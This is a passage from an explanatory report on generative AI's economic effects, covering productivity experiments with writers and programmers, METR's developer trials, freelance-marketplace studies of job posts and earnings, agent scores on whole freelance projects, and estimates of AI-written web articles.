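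A year later, a second paper by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), described a similar trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as revising reports and analysing test results, took about 26 minutes. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by about 8%. AI helped much less with tasks that required other software, such as making slides, but participants had only a text chatbot. The agents of late 2026 can operate such software themselves, so that result is probably out of date.

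In analysis and writing tasks, people working alone scored 3.5 out of 7 on average, and people with AI scored about 4.3, whichever model they had. The models' unassisted answers kept improving, and the best scored about 6. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. Merali concludes that people pull a very good draft back towards their own level. Some may also have asked the model worse questions than the researcher did. In either case, most of the improvement in the models' writing did not carry over to the finished work. Translators' grades, however, did rise with better models.

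Merali also puts these results into Hulten's formula and gets a 20% rise in US productivity over ten years. This is too high even on Merali's own figures, because the calculation uses a projected 175% rise in output per hour where the formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A 175% rise in output per hour means that a task takes 64% less time, and using 64% in the formula lowers the estimate to about 7%. That estimate still assumes AI is worth using on every exposed task, whereas Acemoglu assumed it was worth using on 23% of them.

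### Do novices win?

In most of these experiments the weakest workers gained most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in their 2023 draft that novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more issues per hour, while the rate of the most skilled hardly changed. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated agents improved most, and customers of the top fifth became less satisfied and more likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the tool interrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. Among the translators, better models saved the slower half about four times as much time as they saved the faster half.

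The simplest explanation is that people using ChatGPT hand in similar work. If ChatGPT's press release deserves a 4.5, a writer who would have scored 3 gains a point and a half by submitting it, while a writer who would have scored 4.5 only saves time. Noy and Zhang found something close to this. Writers with low first grades gained one to two points, and writers with high grades kept them and finished faster. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

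A 2026 experiment in Argentina supports this explanation. According to Imas, Guillermo Cruces and co-authors gave 1,174 adults a business problem and let some of them use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education. When everyone then worked without it, the gap was only modestly smaller than before, so the less educated participants' gains had mostly depended on having the assistant. The support agents may have kept more of their gains, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the assistant helped them learn.

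AI can also help stronger performers more than weaker ones. Imas describes a five-month trial in which Nicholas Otis and co-authors gave Kenyan small-business owners an adviser based on GPT-4. It had no effect on average, but owners who were already doing well did about 15% better, while the weakest did 8–10% worse. A business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, and AI probably helps people less with those decisions than with writing.

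Catching up with better writers can raise a low-paid writer's hourly earnings in a piece-rate experiment, but in a market, if anyone with a chatbot can produce an acceptable product description, more people can offer one and the price is likely to fall. Noy and Zhang raise the possibility that wages could fall while productivity rises, and they doubt that demand for advertising could grow as much as demand for software. Demand for freelance writers has fallen since ChatGPT appeared. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy would be very different depending on whether AI raises the wages of low earners or of people who already earn a lot.

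The outcome for workers probably depends on what they add to the AI's draft. A support agent can still check an order, contact the seller and get a refund approved, so a novice who writes better replies is worth more to the employer. The professionals in the ChatGPT experiment added almost nothing that graders could detect. A client who needs only a short, generic text has little reason to pay someone to pass on the AI's version, and will have even less as models get better at such texts.

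## Experiments with programmers

Code is easier to check than prose because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Researchers can therefore test AI coding tools by timing how long programmers take to complete a task correctly. The tools' measured effects range from 56% less time on a task to 19% more. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in the size of the task and in how well the programmers already knew the code, though the tools also improved considerably between the trials.

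### Autocomplete tools

In 2023, Sida Peng and three co-authors ran the best-known early trial. They asked programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave some of them GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool. Those with Copilot finished in 55.8% less time. The job was short and self-contained and came with automatic tests, so it is a good example of low-end code work but not of most other programming. Acemoglu left the trial out of his estimate because he considered it too narrow.

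Kevin Zheyuan Cui and co-authors ran randomised trials of an autocomplete tool in the everyday work of nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers using the tool completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), and junior staff gained more than senior staff. They also made 14% more commits (individual saved code changes) and ran 38% more builds, the step that turns source code into a working program. But Imas notes in his review of the evidence that the share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. Some developers may have been accepting suggestions and running them to see whether they worked.

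In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers one complex task typical of large firms. The engineers needed about 21% less time with the AI features Google had in summer 2024, although the margin of error was wide. Engineers who spent more of their day on code gained more, whereas juniors gained the most at Cui's three firms.

An engineer who needs 21% less time per task completes 27% more tasks per hour, almost the same as the 26% rise in pull requests. The two studies, though quite different in design, therefore both suggest a gain of about a quarter from the autocomplete tools of the time. This assumes that pull requests stayed the same size, which was not guaranteed in Cui's trials.

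### METR's trial on familiar code

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tried to remove this weakness in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They pointed out that programmers with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several pull requests, which raises the count without getting more work done. They also suspected that Peng's web server resembled many programs in the AI's training data, which would have given the tool an unfair advantage. So they measured how long programmers took to complete real tasks that were defined in advance.

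The study recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The projects were ten years old on average and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split anything that would take longer than two hours into smaller tasks.

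For each task, developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the first half of 2025. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any fixes after a colleague's review.

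The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the 19% figure corrects for random assignment having allowed AI on slightly harder tasks. With so few people, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the data make it very unlikely that these tools gave these developers a large speed-up on this work.

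METR's staff labelled 143 hours of the recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests to the AI, waiting for answers, checking the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

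Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI and may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

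Lack of practice is a weaker explanation for the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and people showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. But METR warned that it had too little data to determine how much any one cause mattered. It also said the result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, where most low-end work takes place.

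### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, whose predictions were even less accurate, at savings of 39% and 38%.

The developers were fairly good at forecasting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, and the measured slowdown comes from the hours they reported themselves. But they misjudged how AI had affected those times. A programmer who finishes a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and people may easily mistake easier work for faster work. Less effort benefits the programmer, but it doesn't produce more software.

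In May 2026 METR reported a survey of 349 technical workers. The median worker thought AI had raised the value of their work to between 1.4 and 2 times its previous level, but METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that gain. In the 2025 trial, developers believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed, but their measured speed was 0.84 times normal, an overstatement by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated the multiple by the same factor, the range would fall to between 0.9 and 1.3. The error need not be the same with newer tools, and the survey asked about value rather than speed, so this calculation only indicates how wrong such answers can be.

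Programmers can also give an honest answer to a question that differs from the one an economist has in mind. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) compares three measures of the gain from AI, which it calls uplift:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are those that fill a working day before AI arrives, and new tasks are those that fill it afterwards. For example, a programmer who used to spend her days on difficult bugs that AI can't help with might now spend them building dashboards with AI, each day producing what would have taken her ten days by hand. Her uplift is 1 on the old tasks and 10 on the new ones. The dashboards must be worth at least as much to her as the bug fixes, or she wouldn't have switched. But they can't be worth ten times as much, because then she would already have been building them by hand. The value of her work has therefore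 risen by a factor between 1 and 10, though she could truthfully say that AI makes her ten times faster.

Much low-end code is new work, such as small scripts that nobody would have paid for before. METR's 2025 trial used tasks from the existing to-do lists of mature projects, so it probably came closer to measuring the productivity gain on old tasks, which is at the low end of the range.

### Developers who won't work without AI

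In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with better tools and more participants. By then coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading quickly among open-source developers. METR recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The new participants worked on a wider mix of projects, some of them small or new.

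In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and advised readers not to rely on them. The returning developers needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

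The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing number declined to take part because a coin toss would bar them from using AI on half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it, and another finished none of the tasks for which the coin toss had ruled out AI.

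In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, which is 26% across all ten. If the developer keeps the two tasks with the largest savings out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%. For this reason METR (2026) thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the true gain, and that AI was speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It also calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

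Agents made working time harder to measure because a developer can set an agent to work on one task and move to another while it runs, so it is not obvious how many hours to count toward each. Some developers also said that they produced different work with AI, such as more tests or documentation, so the same assigned task did not always involve the same work.

In METR's latest design, every participant uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked all participants to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model) run faster. They randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human work. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people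 using Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Because everyone has an AI model, few people have a reason to refuse to take part, and because everyone has the same task, nobody can hold back the jobs that suit AI best. Counting only active human time also deals with part of the problem of agents that run in the background. However, the design measures how much better one model is than another, not how much better either is than no AI. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical score, the kind of work AI agents do best, so a gain of 1.8 times there doesn't mean that a software team using Fable 5 would finish its projects in little more than half the time. It does show that people can benefit from a large improvement between two generations of models, at least when the goal is this clear. Merali's office workers, who made the strongest models' drafts worse,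 gained much less from better models.

### Why the results differ

The table puts the trials that compared AI with no AI on one scale. The figure for Cui's trials is converted from the rise in pull requests, on the assumption that developers' hours did not change.

| Trial | AI tools | Work | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and co-authors | Autocomplete | One small web server | −56% |
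| Cui and co-authors | Autocomplete | Everyday work at three firms | about −21% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's AI features, summer 2024 | One complex task | −21% |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbots and early agents | The developers' own mature projects | +19% |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | Late-2025 agents | The developers' own projects | −18%, could be chance |
| METR's second trial, new developers | Late-2025 agents | A wider mix of projects | −4%, could be chance |

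A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, supports the idea that the setting explains much of the difference. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, screened 10,115 records and found 14 studies of programmers' productivity that met their conditions. The studies measured different things, mostly time per task or number of commits, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

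g = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

Across all the studies, Hedges' g was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Hedges' g is the difference between the average results with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. It includes a small correction for studies with few participants. If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.33 means that the average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of those without.

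The average effect (g) was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two figures are too small to distinguish from no effect. The setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies, and most of the rest was unexplained. The true effect varied so much from study to study (with a standard deviation of about 0.47) that the overall average is of little use for predicting the effect in any particular workplace.

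The effect was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias (g = 0.08, with an interval that includes zero) than in those with a higher risk (g = 0.50). With only 14 studies in all, this difference could be due to chance. Leaving out one influential study lowers the overall estimate to 0.24, but it stays positive whichever study is left out.

Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the average gain stayed about the same from 2022 to 2025. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains in programming. This conclusion seems too strong, because a running average includes all the old results and so changes slowly. Researchers also moved from small exercises to harder real projects over the same years, which could hide an improvement in the tools. The analysis ends before the agents of 2026.

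METR's two trials give a better clue about the tools, because ten developers took part in both. The full group of 16 needed 19% more time with AI in the first trial, and the ten who returned needed 18% less in the second. Those ten may differ from the six who didn't return, the tasks in the two trials aren't strictly comparable, for the reasons METR gave, and the intervals overlap slightly. But the bias from held-back tasks makes a speed-up harder to detect, so the improvement is probably real.

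Across the trials, AI generally saved the most time on short, self-contained tasks in code that the programmer didn't know well, and junior programmers usually gained more than senior ones. None of the gains measured in trials of everyday work came close to doubling output. Several generations of tools have appeared since those trials, and nobody has a clean estimate of how much time the agents of late 2026 save compared with working by hand.

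### What programmers stop learning

If AI writes the code, programmers may learn less about it, and they need that knowledge to check what the AI produces. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this with 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) called Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

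Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it do the whole job, or repeatedly asked it to fix errors, mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) therefore makes an exception for explanations in its summary of the harm. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

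Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies of 1,069 students learning to program and found no reliable effect of AI on exam results. The findings depended strongly on whether students could use AI in the exam.

This matters more for the coming years than for today's output. Code review is one of the steps that limit the gains from writing code faster, and someone who has never learned to find errors will be a slow or careless reviewer. It matters much less to a firm that needs only a simple script it can test and throw away.

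### More projects, no more papers

Social scientists write a lot of small programs, mostly to clean data and run statistics. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers, describes a trial that began in March 2026 with researchers who were not yet regular users of coding agents. The trial gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The paper reports that those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

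The researchers with access were more likely to use AI for cleaning data (34%, against 25% in the control group), for analysis (42% against 35%) and for checking whether results held up under other assumptions (39% against 28%). *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the number of papers rose by an estimated 3.5%, with an interval from a 6.4% fall to a 14.5% rise. An AI grader, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the two groups' papers about equally good.

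The middle estimates imply a pass-through from started projects to papers of about a quarter, but the interval is so wide that the true figure could be zero or close to 100%. Six months is also short for academic work, and many projects from the spring may still become papers. A tool for writing code may do little to speed up choosing a question, getting data, or writing and revising the text. The software firms that Chen and Stratton studied also wrote more code with no measurable rise in finished work.

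The two groups also differed less in their use of AI than the design intended. The control group could buy the same tools, and 14% of them paid for Anthropic's Claude Max plan, compared with 31% of those whose free access had ended. Among all the social scientists surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. The trial therefore measured the effect of free access to AI, not the effect of using AI compared with not using it. The next such trial will have even more trouble finding people who don't already use AI.

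Lyttelton and his colleagues also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents before the trial. These early adopters started 24% more projects than the non-users and posted 27% more papers, and the AI grader rated their work higher. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that, in the survey taken before the trial, users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same field and at the same career stage. The trial, which assigned the tool at random, found no difference close to that size. Part of the gap may come from the early adopters' longer experience with agents, but most of it is more likely due to productive researchers taking up new tools sooner. Data on programmers or firms that chose to adopt AI can overstate its effect for the same reason.

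## Freelance marketplaces

Freelance marketplaces give some evidence on whether clients still hire writers and programmers once AI can do much of the work, a question experiments can't answer. On sites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, a client describes a job and names a budget or an hourly rate, freelancers bid for it, and the client hires one of them or nobody. Researchers can see how many jobs clients post, how many people compete for them and what the winners earn.

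### An early test on a small market

AI should affect these sites before it affects ordinary employment. Most employees do a mixture of tasks, so a program that writes well takes over only part of a job, and their contracts are slow to change, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains. A freelance contract often covers one short task with its own price. A client who wants forty product descriptions can try ChatGPT immediately and never post the job.

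The same features make the sites a poor guide to work in general. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, cite an estimate that 8.5 million people worldwide had found work through them by 2020, of whom 2.3 million worked full time. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that the average freelancer in their Upwork records started a job once every two or three months and earned about $200 a month. They could not see what these people earned elsewhere, and they warn that their estimates may not apply to firms, where one job combines many tasks and lasts for years.

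### One estimate, step by step

ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 surprised both clients and freelancers, so economists treat it as a natural experiment. Demirci and colleagues studied about 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from a large global platform, from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for and compared writing, software and engineering jobs, which they call automation-prone, with data entry, audio and video jobs, which they call manual-intensive.

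Posts of every kind fell after November 2022, so a before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading. The study therefore uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a group that AI should have affected less. The table gives the average logarithm of the number of posts per week in each country. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage changes become equal differences.

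| Type of job | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Software, apps and websites | 3.59 | 3.23 | −0.36 |
| Engineering | 1.10 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Audio | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Video | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |

The logarithm of the number of posts fell by 0.363 on average for the three automation-prone types and by 0.127 for the three manual types. If the automation-prone posts would also have fallen by 0.127 without ChatGPT, the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a fall of 0.363 − 0.127 = 0.236. Since e^(−0.236) = 0.79, this is a 21% fall in posts. The full calculation, which also allows for fixed differences between countries and weekly swings on the platform, gives 0.234, also a 21% fall. The estimated fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software and 10% for engineering.

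The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT. Demirci and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups' trends before its release. They also found that the jobs people most often searched for on Google together with the word "ChatGPT" lost the most posts. Using two other statistical methods that rely less on the assumption, they estimated an overall fall of about 16%. The main estimate has a wide margin of error, roughly 7% to 33%.

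The comparison group is also imperfect because it includes data entry, much of which AI can do. Posts for data entry fell as much as posts for engineering. If ChatGPT caused some of that drop, the 21% figure is too low.

Image generators provide a second test with an earlier starting date. After July 2022, job posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17% relative to the manual jobs. The fall was already about 13% before ChatGPT appeared, so a general drop in demand around the end of 2022 can't explain it.

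A missing post means that a client no longer looked for a freelancer on this site. Data on posts can't show whether the client produced the same text with ChatGPT in ten minutes, which would be a real productivity gain, or decided to do without it.

### Lower earnings and more competition

Hui and colleagues collected the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 and compared those who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in occupations less exposed to AI. They report that ChatGPT cut the writers' monthly jobs by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%. After the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, freelancers who offered design, image editing and art lost 2.1% of their jobs and 5.2% of their earnings.

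Much of the gap between these losses and the 21% fall in posts comes from how Hui and colleagues measured the losses. They used a scale that works like a logarithm but accepts zeros. Because most freelancers start no job in a given month, a drop of 0.02 on that scale isn't a 2% fall in jobs. They also estimated that a writer's chance of starting any job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and that writers who did find work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these estimates imply about 14% fewer jobs. The true fall may be larger, because the data leave out people who had closed their accounts by April 2023.

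When clients leave a market, some freelancers should leave too, and the rest might be no worse off. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this with jobs, bids and payments on another leading platform. In fields close to what ChatGPT can do, posts fell by about 20%, relative to other fields, but bids fell by only about 15%. Each remaining job therefore attracted more bidders, and total payments fell by about 27%. (The researchers' own percentages are slightly larger because they read changes in logarithms directly as percentages.)

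So many freelancers stayed partly because ChatGPT also helped them enter new fields. Programming jobs on the platform paid about 44% more than others, and ChatGPT let people without much training attempt them. Demand for exposed programming work fell about as much as demand for other exposed work, but bids fell by only about 8% in programming, compared with 21% in other exposed fields. As a result, bids per job rose by about 22% in programming and 9% in the other exposed fields. Liu and colleagues found no matching difference in the number of new members, so the extra bidders were mostly freelancers already on the site.

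Freelancers who had earned money in exposed fields and kept bidding only there lost about a fifth of their monthly income. Those who moved towards programming kept theirs, though they may simply have been more capable. Of these freelancers, 92% came from developing economies, where this income can be close to the national average per person. Using the corrected percentage, the total loss across all the exposed fields on the platform was about $8 million a year, which is tiny relative to a national economy.

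### Which freelancers lose

Demand did not fall for every skill that AI touches. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than three million posts into 116 groups of skills. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each group as replaceable by language models, complementary to them or unaffected by them, and then checked the labels by hand. Only 12 groups counted as replaceable, while 59 counted as complementary and 45 as unaffected.

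Posts for replaceable skills fell 25% relative to the unaffected groups. The drop was largest for the most routine writing, at 59% for "About Us" pages and 52% for property descriptions, and was concentrated in jobs of one to three weeks. But the number of posts for replaceable skills fell only 7%. Most of the 25% relative decline came from growth elsewhere on the platform that these skills missed.

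Demand in the complementary groups as a whole showed no clear change. Within them, demand for AI chatbot development nearly tripled from a small base, and demand for machine-learning work rose 24%. Posts in these groups asking for novices declined, although novices gained most in many of the experiments. As an explanation, Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI helped firms' own junior staff do work previously sent to cheap freelancers.

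Hui and colleagues found that no sign of quality they tested, including past earnings, success rates and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, softened the losses for writers and designers. They found weak evidence that the best-established freelancers lost more. That would make sense if AI helped weaker competitors write nearly as well, since experts charged more and did not cut their prices much after ChatGPT appeared.

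A good record helped freelancers more when they were changing fields. In Liu and colleagues' data, top-rated freelancers shifted their bids towards programming about five times as much as others did. Clients probably trusted them with unfamiliar work, whereas novices had neither reviews nor the easy jobs that earn a first one.

### The market in 2026

These studies stop in 2023, when the best models were far weaker. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to June 2026. Three of the six researchers work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, which earns its money from freelance work. Both companies would benefit from a finding that AI creates work for freelancers. The researchers state that their comparisons are descriptive and don't establish that ChatGPT caused any change in demand.

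An AI model sorted about 37,000 conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts into the categories that Upwork uses for its jobs. Content writing, such as blog articles and scripts, made up 14.5% of the conversations but 1.3% of Upwork job posts in the first half of 2026. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. The 14.5% does not measure lost jobs, because people ask ChatGPT for many texts that they would never have paid a writer for. But the fall in posts matches the direction found in the earlier studies, and it has lasted.

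Chin and colleagues then compared 63 categories of work. For each one, they divided its share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023 to measure how much people prefer to use AI for that kind of work. The pattern fits substitution in 43 categories, where either people used ChatGPT heavily and the category lost share on Upwork, or they used it little and the category gained share. Of the other 20, six gained share despite heavy use of ChatGPT, and 14 lost share despite light use.

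If ChatGPT use and freelance demand were unrelated, about half of the categories would probably fit by chance, so 43 out of 63 is a moderate link. Some of the exceptions may also reflect gaps in the data. Web development accounted for less than 0.5% of the conversations, yet its share of Upwork posts fell by two percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, the largest fall of any category. Programmers often use coding agents or company accounts, which a sample of personal ChatGPT conversations misses. A category can therefore look lightly exposed to AI even when its workers and clients use it heavily.

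Over the same year, the largest gains were in mobile apps and in video and animation. The share of posts for software testing also rose, by 0.6 percentage points to 8.7%. We would expect this if clients write more code with AI and then need people to check it, though shares of posts can't prove that this is the cause. They also don't show whether freelancers have more work in total, since a category can gain share in a shrinking market.

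Jobs that asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output, had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other jobs in the same category and month. But their posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, and freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients were therefore mostly buying larger projects and paying little more per hour. They may also have chosen AI for projects that were already large, in which case AI didn't raise the budgets.

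### What freelancers report

Interviews can fill some of the gaps in data on job posts, such as how clients and freelancers settle on a price. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Hasan interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Generative AI was part of the work of 21 of them, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both. Most of the 16 thought it would replace others, such as beginners, people who don't update their skills or workers in another field.

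A student who had left graphic design said freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against making a logo for less than five dollars. He said people now made them for one to three dollars, and he blamed new freelancers who underbid, design templates, and AI. Another freelancer said clients offered her less because they could do the job with AI too, an argument that could get them a lower price even if they didn't use AI or were wrong about what it could do. A web developer said clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior person to finish it.

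Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when everyone has the same tools, the price of the work falls with the time it takes. This would explain how a writer can finish a job in 40% less time without earning more. The evidence is thin. Of the 30 participants, 25 were students, only three described price pressure directly, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

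Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, expects the remaining freelance work to get worse and pay less. Freelancers in an unfinished interview study report that clients draft with AI and then pay people less to correct the drafts than they once paid for original work. Translation agencies had already begun paying translators a reduced rate to correct machine translations, although fluent but wrong text can be harder to fix than to write afresh. Rajpal fears that writers who only make corrections will lose their skills, and that better AI will then take over the corrections too. Both are predictions in a position paper, and studies so far haven't measured any loss of skill among freelancers.

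Freelancers can also use AI to learn new skills, but clients may doubt those skills. In *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues surveyed 71 freelancers, interviewed 20 of them, and described a shift from "learning as growth" to "learning as survival", in which freelancers learn whatever will win the next contract. Skills learned from a chatbot come with no certificate, and no teacher or colleague can vouch for them. This is a particular problem for beginners, who have no reviews to show instead.

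### Whole projects done by AI

The evidence above covers what clients and freelancers did. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how well AI agents can do whole freelance jobs. Each agent receives real projects that clients once paid for, and graders compare its work with a human professional's. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%.

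In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. This is much stronger evidence of automation than a time saving in an experiment, because the agent fails unless it delivers a finished product.

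A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that clients could do without 41.3% of freelancers. The agent fails on the other 58.7% of projects, and the client doesn't know in advance which ones. An invented example shows how much this matters. Say a freelancer charges $200 for a job, and trying an agent first costs $25, mostly for the time spent checking the result. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. The average cost per job is then

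$25 + (1 − pass rate) × $200

Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, checking an agent's attempt costs $25, and the client hires the freelancer only if the attempt fails. Trying the agent first then costs an average of $220 at a pass rate of 2.5%, $183 at 21%, and about $142 at 41.3%, which is 29% less than hiring the freelancer directly. The agent starts to save money at a pass rate of 12.5%. Under these assumptions, clients would have had no reason to use agents in October 2025 and a good one a year later, so demand for freelancers could fall suddenly after years in which agents made little difference. If the client had to hire an expert to check the work for $100, even a pass rate of 41.3% would not be enough to save money.

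The index also misses some effects on freelancers. AI may do most of the work on a project it fails, and a freelancer could then finish it in a fraction of the usual time, as the Bangladeshi web developer described. Clients may order more projects once each one is cheaper. The index compares only finished work, so it leaves out writing the brief, answering questions and asking for changes, which someone still has to do.

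Freelancers can lose work even when agents score low. Job posts for writing fell by about 30% in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, almost three years before the best agent reached 2.5%. Clients could stop buying short texts without an agent that could complete a large project. The Upwork data end in June 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't show whether clients have begun to hand whole projects to agents.

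## Books, articles and images published since generative AI

If the clients who stopped hiring freelancers were making the same content with AI, some of it should appear on websites, in online bookshops and in image libraries. Researchers have counted what has been published there since 2022, and some have measured how much of it people buy or view.

### Web articles

The marketing agency Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, AI wrote most of the text in 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and in 48% within two years. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025 and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

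Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a lower figure. Pew examined 10,000 pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026, 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing, though only 10–15% of pages have a date. The figure is probably lower because Pew sampled all kinds of pages, not only articles, and because its dated pages go back to late 2022, when few people used AI.

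Both counts depend on AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags as AI, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses. If we know both, we can correct a count:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

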